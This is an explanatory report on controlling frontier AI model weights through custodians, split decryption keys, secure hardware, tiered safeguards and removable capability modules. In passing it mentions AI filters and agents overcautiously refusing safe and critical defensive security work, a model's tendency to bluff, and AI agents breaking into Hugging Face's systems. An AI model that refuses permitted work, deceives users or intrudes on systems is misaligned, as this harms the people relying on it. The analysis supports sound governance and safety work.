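The single-building rule is a serious problem for training. Developers that want more chips than one site can power may split a training run between several data centres. The sites then have to exchange gradients, which are used to adjust the weights in each copy of the model. A full set of gradients contains one number for each weight, so in the example above it would also be about a terabyte and would take three months to send over the one-megabit link.

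The draft requires firms to use encrypted disks to move anything that exceeds the cap. The task force admits that this may make training across several sites infeasible, or at least force developers to do it very differently. It speculates that sites could train separately and exchange gradients by courier once a day. Ordinary distributed training exchanges updates far more often, and the sites' copies of the model would diverge between deliveries.

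The alternative is a fast network connection between the enclaves. The task force doesn't know whether anyone can secure such a connection against a state over long distances, even with several encryption devices in a row, and asks for advice. If no one can, the largest model that a firm can train under SL5 may depend on how much electricity it can bring to one building.

Disks are also a way around the cap. A terabyte fits on a drive the size of a matchbox, so a corrupt courier could carry out in an afternoon data that would take months to send over the network. But guards can search couriers and count disks, and the rules can require two people to approve each transfer.

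### The firm as its own custodian

Although the facility looks like a government installation, the draft leaves the firm in charge of it. The firm decides which of its models are dangerous enough to need SL5. Its chief security officer or site manager, rather than a government inspector, certifies that the building meets the rules. The firm also chooses which employees may handle the weights, and it can reverse any of these decisions. Because the firm has this control, the draft's safeguards against theft do not protect outsiders if the firm itself is reckless.

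The task force itself questions how much assurance a firm's own certificate provides compared with government accreditation, and whether a private employer can vet its staff well enough.

The draft sorts jobs into five levels of sensitivity. Everyone fills in a long background form modelled on the one the American government uses for security clearances, and the two highest levels add interviews with the applicant and references. The firm repeats the screening every 18 months at the lowest level and every 13 months at the highest. But it can use only sources that a private company may lawfully consult, so it can't ask an intelligence agency whether an applicant has been meeting foreign spies. Privacy laws in states such as California and Illinois may also limit how closely it can monitor employees.

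The task force suggests that firms may need government help, through contracts for classified work, arrangements for sharing information, or new legal powers. This help could also give firms access to better equipment, such as the encryption devices that the National Security Agency certifies for government and contractor use. The government could provide all of this help without holding the weights.

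A government that wanted custody could use the same design and replace the firm's security chief with its own official. The firm's researchers would become remote users of a government facility. They could still send in requests and signed programs, but the official would decide which programs ran and how much data came out. The limit on outgoing data would also prevent the firm from copying its own model back over the network without the official noticing. The facility would not need unproven inventions like secure weight modules, or a decryption key divided among several holders, although a custodian could add either.

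### OpenAI's model at Los Alamos

The best-documented case of a company placing frontier weights in a government facility is Venado, a supercomputer at Los Alamos. However, the users in this case are government laboratories, which run a copy of the weights that the company supplied.

Axios' *OpenAI to provide its models to Los Alamos, other national labs* (2025) reported the agreement on 30 January 2025. The plan was to install o1 or a related reasoning model, but by the time the briefcases arrived in May, the choice was o3. According to Keating, researchers first used o3 for a wide range of science, and the laboratory then moved Venado to a secure network so they could use the model for weapons research.

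Control of the machine is fairly clear. Venado is a government computer at Los Alamos National Laboratory, which belongs to the National Nuclear Security Administration, the part of the Energy Department responsible for nuclear weapons. A private contractor, Triad National Security, manages the laboratory for the agency. So even this example of government custody relies on a company for the daily work, though that company did not develop the model.

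Scientists at the three laboratories that share Venado send questions to the model from their desktop computers, much as other people use ChatGPT. The intended uses include studying how plutonium ages and working on guardrails against biological threats (NNSA, 2025). The machine is not connected to the wider internet, and officials did not let Keating ask the model questions when he visited in January 2026.

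The case also shows how users can lose access when a custodian changes the rules. The laboratory had a good reason to move Venado to the secure network, but the move cut off a number of research projects that had been using it. Keating describes this as a major reason for two new supercomputers, Mission and Vision, which the laboratory planned to introduce in the summer of 2026. One is for weapons research and the other for less secret work. Demand for the model had been overwhelming, and Gary Grider, who runs high-performance computing at the laboratory, told Keating that he was "surprised how fast people became dependent on it".

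Much less is public about who maintains the model. Engadget's *OpenAI partners with US National Laboratories on research and nuclear weapon safety* reports OpenAI's statement that researchers with security clearances would review some of the uses and advise on AI safety. This is a consulting role and doesn't establish who repairs the software. Laboratory staff presumably maintain the hardware. Fixing a fault in the model or the software that runs it would probably require someone from OpenAI or Microsoft with the right clearance, but neither Los Alamos nor NNSA described such an arrangement when they announced the launch.

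They also did not explain how updates arrive. On a network without an internet connection, OpenAI can't replace the model remotely as it does for ordinary customers. The simplest explanation is that someone brings a new copy in person, as in May 2025, but there may be another approved route. Los Alamos named o3 as the model in August 2025, and Keating's April 2026 article mentions no later one. This is weak evidence that the laboratory was still using o3, since it may not announce every change.

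Delayed updates matter when a model has a known fault. A commenter on van der Weij's post about the installation worried about o3's readiness to bluff and hoped that the laboratory used it only where people could verify the results. The commenter gave no evidence of a mistake at Los Alamos. If OpenAI corrected such a fault in a newer version, its commercial customers could get it the same day, but the copy on Venado would keep the fault until somebody replaced it.

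The announcements also omit important terms: whether the laboratory may fine-tune the model, whether OpenAI can see how scientists use it, what prevents someone from copying the weights off the machine, and whether OpenAI can demand its copy back. Returning it could be difficult if the laboratory trained the model on classified data, because the altered weights might contain secrets that OpenAI's staff aren't allowed to see. Keating writes that data from old nuclear tests is now used to train AI, but he does not connect this training with o3.

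### Security risks of the partnerships

A government laboratory is better guarded than most companies, but a partnership between the two can create new targets. *A Security Perspective on U.S. National Labs' AI Partnerships*, a commentary from the Center for Strategic and International Studies in Washington, points out that the most sensitive weapons systems run on closed networks, which are still vulnerable to attack, while much of the work around them takes place on less restricted computers. AI projects may use those computers to prepare data or test programs. An intruder seeking a company's trade secrets could then also learn something about nuclear weapons.

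This overlap could make an ordinary theft more dangerous. If American officials found a foreign intruder near a nuclear laboratory's systems, they might think he was preparing to attack the weapons programme when he only wanted a company's model. They might retaliate more strongly than they would for commercial spying. CSIS notes that the prospect of stronger retaliation could also deter some thieves. That would work only if the thieves knew about the nuclear connection, which they may not discover until they are inside the systems.

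Thieves can also attack a partner with weaker security instead of the laboratory itself. CSIS cites Silk Typhoon, a hacking group linked to China, which has used stolen access keys and compromised cloud accounts to get data from valuable targets. CSIS is particularly concerned about the American Science Cloud, a government plan to share scientific data among agencies, companies and universities. It recommends strict checks on who may join and keeping the most sensitive data at the laboratories.

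The commentary cites no breach at Venado, and its warnings about shared data apply less to a copy of a model on a closed network. Its argument about weak partners does apply to the weights, because OpenAI kept its own copies of o3. The guards at Los Alamos can protect the secrets that scientists type into the model, but someone could still steal the weights from a commercial data centre.

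## Dividing control of the decryption keys

A custodian would have to run a data centre to guard the machines, but it can leave the machines, staff and customers to the firm if it guards only the decryption key. The key is usually 256 bits long, short enough to write on a card, while the encrypted weights may fill a terabyte.

A simple version of the arrangement has four steps:

1. The firm generates a random key and encrypts the weights with it.
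2. The custodian creates a pair of keys, one public and one secret. The firm encrypts the weight key with the custodian's public key and stores the result beside the weights.
3. The firm deletes the unencrypted weights and its plain copy of the weight key.
4. Whenever the firm starts a machine, it sends the encrypted weight key to the custodian. If the custodian agrees, it decrypts the weight key and returns it over a secure connection. The machine then decrypts the weights into its memory.

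The custodian never receives the weights, so it can stop the firm from starting the model but can't run the model itself. The third step is hard to check because the firm had the unencrypted weights when it trained the model, and no outsider can prove that it kept no backup.

The custodian's secret key is a single point of failure. If the custodian loses it, nobody can open the file again. If a thief copies both the key and the file, the thief has the model. Spare copies of the key protect against loss but make theft easier.

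### How to split a key

*How to Share a Secret* (Shamir, 1979) opens with a puzzle about eleven scientists who want a cabinet to open only when at least six of them are present. With ordinary padlocks, they would need 462 locks, and each scientist would have to carry 252 keys. Shamir solved this problem with school algebra, giving each person one number instead of a set of keys.

The method relies on the fact that two points determine a straight line, three points determine a parabola, and in general k points determine a polynomial of degree k − 1 or less. To split a secret among n holders so that any k can recover it, a computer chooses a polynomial

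q(x) = a₀ + a₁x + a₂x² + … + aₖ₋₁xᵏ⁻¹

where a₀ is the secret and the other coefficients are random. The first holder receives q(1), the second q(2), and so on. Any k holders can combine their points, work out the polynomial and calculate its value at zero, which is the secret.

Suppose the secret is 7 and any two of three holders should be able to recover it. All the arithmetic is modulo 11, so only the remainder after division by 11 counts. The computer picks the line q(x) = 7 + 3x and gives the holders its values at x = 1, 2 and 3, which are 10, 2 (the remainder of 13) and 5 (the remainder of 16). The first two holders can subtract 10 from 2 to find the slope, −8, which is the same as 3 modulo 11. They then subtract 3 from 10 to get the line's value at x = 0, which is the secret, 7.

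A thief who steals only the first holder's number knows that the line passes through 10 at x = 1. But each of the eleven possible secrets fits exactly one line through that point, so he learns nothing about the secret, and a faster computer wouldn't help him. A real system replaces 11 with a prime number larger than any possible key, and each share is about as long as the key.

The holders can also replace their shares without changing the secret. A computer generates a new random polynomial with the same value at zero and gives each holder a new point on it. A thief who steals one share before the replacement and another after it cannot combine them to recover the secret, because the points come from different polynomials.

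Some holders can have more shares than others. A scheme might require three shares, give the firm two, and give one each to three public bodies. The firm could start the model with the help of any one public body, and the public bodies could start it without the firm only if all three agreed.

### Outages and theft

Dividing a key among more holders can make it safer but also harder to use. Suppose each holder is reachable 99% of the time and has a 5% chance of having its share stolen during the life of the key, and that the holders are independent.

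These figures assume that each holder is independently reachable 99% of the time and has an independent 5% chance of having their share stolen. If decryption requires both of two holders, the key is available 0.99 × 0.99 = 98.01% of the time, and the chance that a thief gets both shares is 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.25%. If any two of three holders are enough, the key is available when at least two are reachable, which is 0.99³ + 3 × 0.99² × 0.01, or 99.97% of the time. The chance that a thief gets at least two shares is then 0.05³ + 3 × 0.05² × 0.95, or 0.725%.

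| Shares needed | Key available | Expected downtime per year | Chance of theft |
|---|---|---|---|
| One of one | 99% | 3.7 days | 5% |
| Two of two | 98.01% | 7.3 days | 0.25% |
| Two of three | 99.97% | 2.6 hours | 0.725% |
| Three of five | 99.999% | 5 minutes | 0.116% |

Requiring both of two key holders cuts the risk of theft to a twentieth of that with a single holder, but doubles the downtime. Requiring two of three reduces both theft risk and downtime compared with a single holder. Requiring three of five reduces both compared with two of two, but it means finding five trustworthy organisations.

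In November 2025, the IACR, an academic association of cryptographers, lost access to the result of its online election. It had divided the decryption key among three trustees and required all three to take part in decrypting the result. Schneier's *IACR Nullifies Election Because of Lost Decryption Key* reports that one trustee, Moti Yung, irretrievably lost his key and the association had to annul the vote. The IACR repeated the election and decided that two of three keys would be enough in future, according to heise online's *WTF*. An association can repeat an election fairly cheaply, but a firm that lost its only copy of a frontier model would have to train it again.

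### When the holders are not independent

The figures in the table understate the risk if one event can affect several holders. Three agencies might buy their key-storage devices from the same supplier, rent space from the same cloud company, or employ the same contractor to maintain the system. Suppose a break-in at a common supplier has an additional 1% chance of exposing every share at once. The risk of theft under two of three then rises from 0.725% to about 1.7%, and under three of five from 0.116% to about 1.1%. Adding more holders can't bring the risk below 1%, because the thief doesn't have to steal the shares separately.

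The holders' staff can also be a weakness. Benaloh, Naehrig and Pereira (2024) write that human trustees in verifiable elections rarely understand their responsibilities clearly. Officials who look after a key share as a minor part of their job might all follow the same bad instructions.

A political order is harder to guard against than a faulty device. If two of three holders are agencies under the same president, he can order both to release their shares, or both to refuse. A new identity system for AI agents in China, described in *Accountable yet Anonymous AI Agents* (He, Shan and colleagues, 2026), has this weakness. The Ministry of Public Security knows who a person is, and the State Information Center knows which agent belongs to which pseudonym. Neither can identify an agent's owner alone, but the state can compel both. The paper acknowledges this and adds that a cryptographic split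 has the same limit when all the holders are in one jurisdiction. One of its authors works at the State Information Center, which makes the admission credible.

He and colleagues argue that splitting control between agencies at least leaves a record in two places when somebody compels them. That would help a firm only if a court or another independent body could see the record and act on it. Holders in different branches of government, or different countries, would be more independent but would probably take longer to agree.

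The threshold also determines who has a veto. Shamir warned that giving every member a veto "can paralyze the activities of the group". If a firm and an agency each hold one of two required shares, either can stop the model. If a third body holds a share and any two are enough, the firm and the third body can start the model when the agency is offline or objects. A missing share has the same effect whether its holder is absent or unwilling, so a custodian with a real veto can also halt the service by accident, unless emergency release rules provide another way to obtain the key.

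### Releasing the key once

Splitting a key determines who can release it, but not what happens to it afterwards. In Shamir's basic scheme, the holders combine their shares on one device, which rebuilds the whole key, so whoever controls that device can copy the key.

Threshold decryption lets the holders decrypt data without rebuilding the secret key. Each holder uses its own share to carry out part of the decryption, and a computer combines the partial results. *Fully Homomorphic Encryption for Statistical Modeling* (2026) describes an example in which three sites jointly fitted a statistical model to encrypted medical data. Decryption required a contribution from every site, and the results matched an ordinary calculation to within about two parts in a trillion. The American standards agency NIST is working on standards for such methods, although Brzuska, Klooß and Woo (2025) found that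 researchers still defined their security in different ways.

This protects the custodians' key, but the operator still needs the weight key to run the model. Once that key reaches an ordinary machine, the operator can save the decrypted weights and never has to ask the custodians again. Such a one-time release may be enough if the custodians only want to delay a launch until tests are complete. If they want to be able to stop the model later, they need continuing control over the machines that run it.

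Software alone can't yet provide this at a reasonable speed. Some cryptographic methods can run a model without ever decrypting it, but *Towards Provable (In)Secure Model Weight Release Schemes* (Yang, Tang and colleagues, 2025) reports that these methods take orders of magnitude more time and resources than ordinary inference. Other schemes disguise the weights so that users can run a slower version of the model without learning the originals. Yang and colleagues were able to recover the original weights from one of these schemes, TaylorMLP.

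### Keys for approved machines only

The custodian's continued control depends on hardware. Confidential computing lets the custodian release the key to a sealed-off region of the processor without ever giving it to the operator.

Nvidia's H100 was the first graphics chip with this feature, according to *Model-Native Computing Architecture* (2026). *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) describes how the chip proves its identity. The manufacturer burns secret keys into the chip. When the chip starts, it checks that its built-in software carries a valid signature, then produces a signed report on its state. A custodian could compare this report with a list of approved chips and programs, and send the weight key only if everything matched.

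A commercial service already combines these checks with a split key. *EigenAI* (2026) describes a system in which several key holders each send a share of the key to a machine that has proved it is running approved software. The machine rebuilds the key in temporary memory, does the work and erases the key. The system protects users' requests rather than model weights, but a custodian could use the same steps to protect weights.

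Requiring the custodian to approve the software makes repairs harder. Even a small correction changes the program's cryptographic fingerprint, so the machine won't receive a key until the custodian adds the new version to its approved list. The operator also can't look inside the sealed region to find out what went wrong. Gekker and colleagues say the difficulty of responding to incidents without seeing inside is one of the barriers that keep firms from using confidential computing today.

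The custodian can make each permission expire, so that it doesn't have to trust the operator to switch the model off. Longer permissions let the service survive longer outages at the custodian, but they can also delay a shutdown. If a permission lasts 24 hours and the operator renews it every 12, the service can survive an outage of at least 12 hours, but the custodian may have to wait up to 24 hours to stop the model. Permissions of 30 days, renewed every 15, would protect customers from almost any technical fault, but a dangerous model could keep running for a month.

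Some proposals would build the expiry date into the chips. Ansari describes a RAND scheme in which a chip without a valid licence slows to 1% of its normal performance. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* estimates that developers could produce a version for existing chips within a year by changing the chips' built-in software, but says a capable attacker could easily circumvent it. A more secure design would spread thousands of tiny locks across the chip, each of which would stop working without a fresh licence. Ten thousand of them would take up less than 1% of an H100, but no working prototype exists.

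### What confidential computing leaves out

Companies can already buy confidential computing, and Gekker and colleagues report that Microsoft and OpenAI, and Amazon and Anthropic, are working to run models with it. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) also mentions a prototype that tests a model without showing the weights to the tester or the test to the developer. None of these commercial and research projects gives a government the key to a frontier model.

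The commercial products assume that the attacker mostly works through software. *TESSERA* (Naskar, 2026), a design for decrypting weights inside a chip, treats everything inside the chip's surface as trusted, so it does not cover attackers who cut the chip open, deliberately cause electrical faults, or tamper with it at the factory. Naskar calls these exclusions consistent with standard security models. The design also excludes attacks that measure physical signals, such as power use, to work out what a chip is doing.

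These exclusions are reasonable when a firm rents machines from a large cloud company and mainly fears hackers or a dishonest administrator. They are a much bigger problem when the custodian distrusts the operator, because the operator may own the building and have years alone with the hardware. The record against software attacks isn't reassuring either, as Ansari points to repeated flaws in SGX, Intel's older version of the technology.

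*The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) argues more optimistically that firms can protect weights on current hardware without special governance chips, and cites a system that runs a company's model inside a sealed region on the user's device. Such protection may well work against ordinary customers, but the example isn't evidence that it would stop a state or a frontier laboratory.

Ansari thinks governments should settle for hardware that reveals tampering, as international nuclear inspections do, rather than demand hardware that nobody can break. That standard suits a treaty that limits how much computing each country uses, because the other countries can respond once they detect a violation. It suits weights less well, because by the time an inspector finds a broken seal, the operator may have a copy that can't be taken back.

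The arrangement also depends on the chip manufacturer. Gekker and colleagues note that in current systems the hardware vendor manages keys by default. A custodian that relies on Nvidia's chips has to trust that Nvidia guards its own keys and has not signed false identities for a government. Foreign members of an international scheme might not accept an American company in that role.

### Model locking

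*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (September 2025) describes "model locking", under which the firm would never have the unencrypted weights outside the chips. This would close a gap in ordinary key arrangements, where the firm encrypts the model only after training it and so has an original unencrypted copy.

A small secure processor would sit between each AI chip and the rest of the data centre and control all data entering or leaving the chip. It would encrypt any weights the chip sent out, so a copy would work only on approved chips. Several parties might have to agree before the developer received the decryption key needed to deploy the model.

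Governments would have to require such chips for large or risky training runs, since a firm could otherwise buy ordinary ones. Inspectors would check that firms were using the required chips and watch for public releases of unapproved models, which would be clear evidence that a firm had broken the lock.

The lock would not stop internal use, so a laboratory that wanted the model for its own research would keep most of the benefits. The custodian would also have no part in training, so the laboratory could fix most faults on the approved chips without asking, and would depend on the custodian only once it deployed the model.

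None of this hardware exists yet. The paper cites an estimate of one to five years for the research and rates the scheme as difficult to implement. Ansari is more sceptical about a related idea, requiring several governments to approve a training run with their keys. He classes it as speculative, says no prototype exists, and lists as an open question what to do when one signatory doesn't respond.

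Somebody would also have to update the secure processors. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) describes a design for such devices that would allow a rule change only if enough named parties authorised it, and might require different parties for different changes. This would prevent one government from quietly rewriting the rules, but the parties would also have to agree before anybody could repair a serious flaw in the devices.

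### Secure weight modules

The secure weight module, the sealed device that Gekker and colleagues proposed in July 2026, would go further than model locking by controlling every use of the model. Banks already use sealed devices to protect cryptographic keys, but those contain fairly simple circuits, while a secure weight module would need roughly the power of a full AI chip. Their design would leave out the operating system and all general-purpose instructions, so that an intruder could not load a program to copy the weights. The device would keep the weights in write-once storage, separate from the memory for questions and answers. An independent monitor would watch for any operation that wasn't part of normal inference.

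*Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) describes existing materials and memory that the enclosure could use to detect tampering and erase secrets in response. But AI chips produce much more heat than ordinary computer hardware, and the enclosure has to let it out without giving an attacker a way in. Existing American standards for tamper resistance weren't written with attacks by states in mind. A false alarm could also wipe the weights, and the operator would then need the custodian to reload them.

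Gekker and colleagues aim for a loss of performance below 10%. The operator's loss of flexibility would be greater. An inference-only module can't fine-tune the model, so to correct a harmful tendency, the operator would have to make a new version elsewhere, with access to the weights, and load it into new or reset devices. Staff would diagnose faults from signed error reports and a limited set of measurements. These might show that a circuit had failed, but would be less useful for working out why the model had started to give bad advice.

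*Model-Native Computing Architecture* describes an even more rigid option, building the weights permanently into the chip's transistors. A custodian could then control the model by counting chips like weapons, but every correction to the weights would require manufacturing new chips.

### The Clipper chip

The United States has previously tried to give each of two government bodies half of a key, in a programme for telephone encryption. The White House's *Statement by the Press Secretary* (1993) announced the programme on 16 April of that year as a voluntary way to protect private calls while meeting the needs of the police. It centred on the Clipper chip, which encrypted calls with a secret algorithm from the National Security Agency.

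Each Clipper chip had its own 80-bit key. The government would split a copy of the key between two escrow agents. Investigators with legal authority to tap a phone could obtain both parts, rebuild the key and listen. In Shamir's scheme, this would be a threshold of two out of two, so a single corrupt agent could not expose anybody's calls.

To create a market, the White House directed the Attorney General to buy encryption devices with money from the Justice Department's fund of forfeited assets. EFF (1993), a digital civil liberties group, expected the government to use its leverage to press every maker of telephone equipment to adopt the chip, and complained that officials had made up their minds before any public discussion. Because the algorithm was secret, independent cryptographers couldn't examine it in the usual way.

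The choice of agents caused another dispute. In February 1994, the government named NIST, part of the Commerce Department, and a division of the Treasury. Both answered to the president, so the split offered some protection against a corrupt official but little against an improper presidential order. EFF (1994) protested that the administration would not reconsider its selection. Later that year, a researcher showed that users could bypass the mechanism that gave investigators access. The programme remained voluntary, buyers had other ways to encrypt their calls, and by 1996 the chip was defunct.

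Governments that want to hold the keys to AI models would face some of the same objections, especially if they chose two agencies under one leader or kept the design secret. But they could enforce the scheme more easily, because there are only a few frontier developers and all of them need specialised chips, whereas anybody could buy a different telephone.

Clipper provides little evidence about the harm an unavailable key holder can cause, because the phones worked without the escrow agents. Only investigators needed the agents, so callers would not have noticed if the Treasury's half of the keys had been out of reach for a weekend. If a firm needed the Treasury's share to restart a failed AI service, the same delay would keep the service offline all weekend.

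## Holding back only the dangerous capabilities

If a whole model is locked, a refusal or a fault at the custodian can stop all use of it. If the custodian holds only the dangerous capabilities, such as advanced help with hacking or virology, the firm can run a general model freely, and most customers don't notice when the custodian is offline.

Holding back only a dangerous skill requires separating it from the rest of the model. A developer can put different filters around the same weights, train the model so that certain knowledge sits in removable parts, or hide that knowledge behind a secret arrangement of the weights.

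### One model with different safeguards

AI companies already sell models with different filters for different users. On 9 June 2026, Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 for the public and Claude Mythos 5 for a small group of cyberdefenders and infrastructure providers. The two products share one underlying model, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026). When a customer asks Fable for certain kinds of help with hacking, biology or chemistry, the system passes the request to a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8. Mythos has fewer of these safeguards.

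Nachez reports in *Same model, different safeguards* that Anthropic describes the safeguards as a layer applied during inference, separate from the weights. The firm can therefore correct an overcautious filter without retraining the model. Anthropic said it had deliberately made the filters cautious and that they would block some harmless requests, although they act in fewer than 5% of sessions on average.

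Access programmes determine who gets the stronger version. Anthropic first offered Mythos 5 through Project Glasswing, in collaboration with the US government. The public version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra refuses advanced hacking requests, but at the launch in September 2026, OpenAI said it planned to offer less restrictive safeguards through its Daybreak programme.

Neither programme is a case of government custody, because the firms kept the weights and the stronger versions. The government did influence who could join, and it forced Fable offline in June.

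A government custodian would struggle to take over only Mythos, the stronger version, because it has the same weights as Fable. A firm that can run Fable on its own machines can also run Mythos by switching off some filters. To keep Mythos from Anthropic, the custodian would still have to control the whole model, either by taking Fable's weights too or by requiring sealed machines that lift the filters only with its permission.

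Rivals may also soon release models as capable as the restricted version. Anthropic reported that an earlier model, Claude Mythos Preview, could exploit previously unknown flaws in major operating systems and browsers. Saebo, Piccoli and colleagues (2026) note in *CyberDualEval* that OpenAI soon released GPT-5.5 to the public with similar or slightly better hacking skills. A custodian that held one firm's strongest version would therefore need to hold its rivals' as well.

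### How well filters tell defence from attack

Saebo and colleagues tested ten models on 430 software vulnerabilities. They asked each model to explain each flaw, write a proof of concept that triggers it, and write an exploit that gives an attacker something useful, such as control of a server. Three security experts rated how close each proof of concept would bring an attacker to a working attack. The researchers counted the explanations and the 157 milder proofs of concept as safe, and everything else as risky.

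Five of the seven closed models refused every risky request, but also refused 28% to 62% of the safe ones. None of the five wrote even the mildest proof of concept. The three open-weight models refused at most ten of the 1,290 requests and completed about 60% of the risky ones that the researchers could check.

The provider's filters or a switch to another model accounted for 99.5% of the closed models' refusals, so the results show more about the filters than about how the models themselves would respond.

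Some systems also responded differently depending on the stated purpose of a request, even though nobody verified it. When users mentioned a lab assignment, GPT-5.6 Terra's rate of correct refusals fell from 54.5% to 20.8%. Opus 5.5 became more cautious and helped with 37.0% of safe requests, down from 53.4%. Programmes like Glasswing can avoid some of this guesswork by checking in advance who the users are.

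Overcautious filters can hinder defenders in an emergency. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Saebo and colleagues recount that frontier agents refused to help with critical defensive work, so Hugging Face switched to open-weight models that it ran itself. This worked because the open models were good enough. If only a custodian's model could have done the job, the defenders would have had to wait for access.

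### Putting knowledge in removable parts

A filter leaves the dangerous skill in the weights. Developers can instead leave dangerous texts out of the training data, but they then need a separate training run for each version, and the model can still learn from any texts they miss. Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient Routing*, proposed a way to get both versions from one run:

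1. The developer reserves a small part of the network for the dangerous subject.
2. During training, the software steers what the model learns from labelled material on that subject into the reserved part.
3. After training, the developer keeps the complete model and makes a second copy with the reserved part deleted.

Cloud and colleagues tested this method on a model with 0.7 billion parameters, applying it to 20 terms related to virology, such as "virus" and "vaccine". Deleting the reserved part made the model much worse at predicting biology texts relevant to weapons. But its predictions of ordinary text got even worse, and they had to train the model further to restore its general ability.

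In *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025), Shilov, Cloud and colleagues developed a more precise version called selective gradient masking. They trained a model with 254 million parameters on English Wikipedia and reserved about 2% to 3% of each layer's components for biology. Training on biology articles could change only the reserved weights. When training on some of the other articles, they switched the reserved weights off so that the rest of the network learned to work without them.

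After the deletion, the model knew less biology than a model with the same level of general knowledge that was trained without the biology articles. This is possible because other Wikipedia articles also contain biology. Once the reserved part is good at biology, it handles much of the biology in those articles too, so the other weights learn less of it. Cloud and colleagues call this effect absorption.

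Shilov and colleagues measured absorption in a smaller model trained on English and Spanish children's stories. The training data included 144 million unlabeled Spanish tokens. After the deletion, the model was only as good at Spanish as an ordinary model trained on about one million Spanish tokens. Training the Wikipedia version to the same general ability as an ordinary model took about 5% to 6% more computing.

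Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, extended the approach to several subjects. They added four small modules to each layer of a network, so that the layer calculates

output = core(x) + m₁ · virology(x) + m₂ · cybersecurity(x) + m₃ · nuclear physics(x) + m₄ · Lisp(x)

where x is the layer's input and each m is 1 if the module is on and 0 if it is off. (Lisp is a programming language that stood in for a company's private code.) Four modules allow 16 different versions from one training run.

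With 800 million parameters, this model performed about as well as five separately trained models with different subjects left out, using a fifth of the computing. Larger versions also closely matched such models in tests with up to 5 billion parameters, which is still far below frontier size.

When half the labels were missing, the modules worked better than ordinary filtering. With filtering, the model predicted texts on the excluded subjects as well as a normal model that had completed 85% of its training, but with the modules it did only as well as one that had completed 60%. Even 60% is far from zero, partly because general language ability helps a model predict any text.

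In a custody arrangement, the firm could run the core while the custodian held the modules. To use the modules, the custodian would need its own copy of the core and enough machines to run it, because the core and the modules combine their results in every layer and can't practically run in separate buildings. The firm could also have kept a copy of the modules when it trained them.

*FlexOlmo* (Shi, Bhagia and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that avoids the second problem. It is for organisations that want to contribute to a model without sharing their data. Each organisation freezes a copy of the same public model and trains its own module alongside it. The modules can later work together without joint training. The public model had 7 billion parameters, and adding seven modules brought the total to 37 billion. When the researchers removed the news module, the system became worse at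 writing news but did about as well on other tasks.

A government laboratory could use this method to train a module on classified data without giving the data to the firm. But lending the firm the module later could leak some of the data. Shi and colleagues gave their system the opening words of 10,000 mathematical documents from the training data. With the maths module, the system reproduced 0.7% of the documents almost word for word, compared with 0.1% for a model that wasn't trained on them. They recommend training with formal privacy protection if the data is sensitive.

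### A secret arrangement of the weights

*Toward Open Weight Models Without Risks* (El Feghali, Patel and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way to publish all of a model's weights while restricting some of its abilities. Everyone downloads the same file, which works as an ordinary model. A secret key lists which pieces of the network to swap. These pieces contain about 5% of the weights, and swapping them gives the model additional abilities.

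The developer first trains both arrangements on ordinary text. It then trains the movable pieces on private material in their secret arrangement, and penalises any change in the public model's behaviour.

In one test, a model with 650 million parameters learned Spanish in the secret arrangement but not in the public one. In another, the researchers taught the secret arrangement to follow instructions. Its answers won more than 85% of comparisons judged by another AI model, while the public arrangement's answers won about 15%. In a third, a model with 180 million parameters trained on 400 invented biographies recalled every fact when in the secret arrangement and none when in the public one.

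The key for a model with 100 billion parameters would take up less than 300 kilobytes, so a custodian could easily store it or split it among several holders. But anyone who learned the key could unlock every copy of the file, and the holders couldn't withdraw that access.

The method also has no cryptographic proof of security. In the biography test, a random 90% of the key was almost useless, but El Feghali and colleagues did not test an attacker who searches systematically for the right arrangement. The private training leaves statistical traces that partly reveal which pieces move.

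### Retraining the missing skill

Someone who obtains the general model can try to restore the missing skill by fine-tuning. The experiments tested this in different ways:

| Method | Model size | What the tester tried to restore | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient routing | 0.7 billion | Virology, using two texts | Much of the ability returned, but predictions stayed worse than before the deletion |
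| Selective gradient masking | 254 million | Biology, until it reached the normal level | 92 million tokens of biology, against 13 million after a conventional unlearning method |
| Switchable modules | 50 million to 5 billion | Each removed subject, using about 0.5 million tokens | About as resistant as a model that had never seen the subject |
| Secret arrangement | 180 million | 400 invented biographies, using half of them | None of the other half recovered |
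| FlexOlmo | 37 billion | Not part of the main experiments | Unknown |

The biology result is encouraging because restoring the subject took about two-thirds as much material as the roughly 137 million tokens used to teach it. The test of the modules was easier. Roland and colleagues say an attacker with much more data or computing could partly restore a skill even in a model that had never learned it.

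The biographies are a special case, because nobody can work out one invented person's salary from another's. A general skill is easier to restore. The public arrangement lacked Spanish ability, but anyone with enough Spanish text could presumably train it in, as with any other model. Removal therefore protects best when the attacker can't get the training material, as with classified data. If the material is public, removal mainly makes the attack more work.

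An attacker may not need to retrain the model. Shilov and colleagues expect that users could get around their method by supplying the missing information in a prompt, and they recommend the method only as one of several layers of protection.

### Overlapping skills and isolated facts

Dangerous capabilities are particularly hard to separate from useful ones in cybersecurity, because defenders and attackers look for the same flaws. Defenders often also have to trigger a flaw to demonstrate it to the software's maintainers, which is a step towards an attack. *To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack* (2026) argues that defenders need controlled research into attacks because attackers will explore the same methods anyway.

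Some defensive work is much less useful to attackers, though. Saebo and colleagues gave two open-weight models working proofs of concept and asked them to write exploits. With the most dangerous kind, DeepSeek's model succeeded in 26 of 27 cases, compared with 15 without a proof of concept. The proofs of concept helped much more at the third of the four danger levels than at the second, so a custodian could reasonably release those at the lower two levels to everyone.

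That approach separates requests rather than skills, since a model that can write a mild proof of concept may well be able to write a dangerous one. Current systems also separate requests poorly. Opus 4.8 refused 93% of the lower-risk requests for proofs of concept but only 76% of the higher-risk ones.

Removing the skill from the weights may be even harder. In the experiment with switchable modules, the cybersecurity module learned from research papers, while the core learned from ordinary computer code. The researchers measured how well the model predicted text, not whether it could find flaws in software. A model that understands code well might find flaws without having read any security papers. Roland and colleagues acknowledge that clean separation may be impossible when a dangerous skill overlaps heavily with a useful one.

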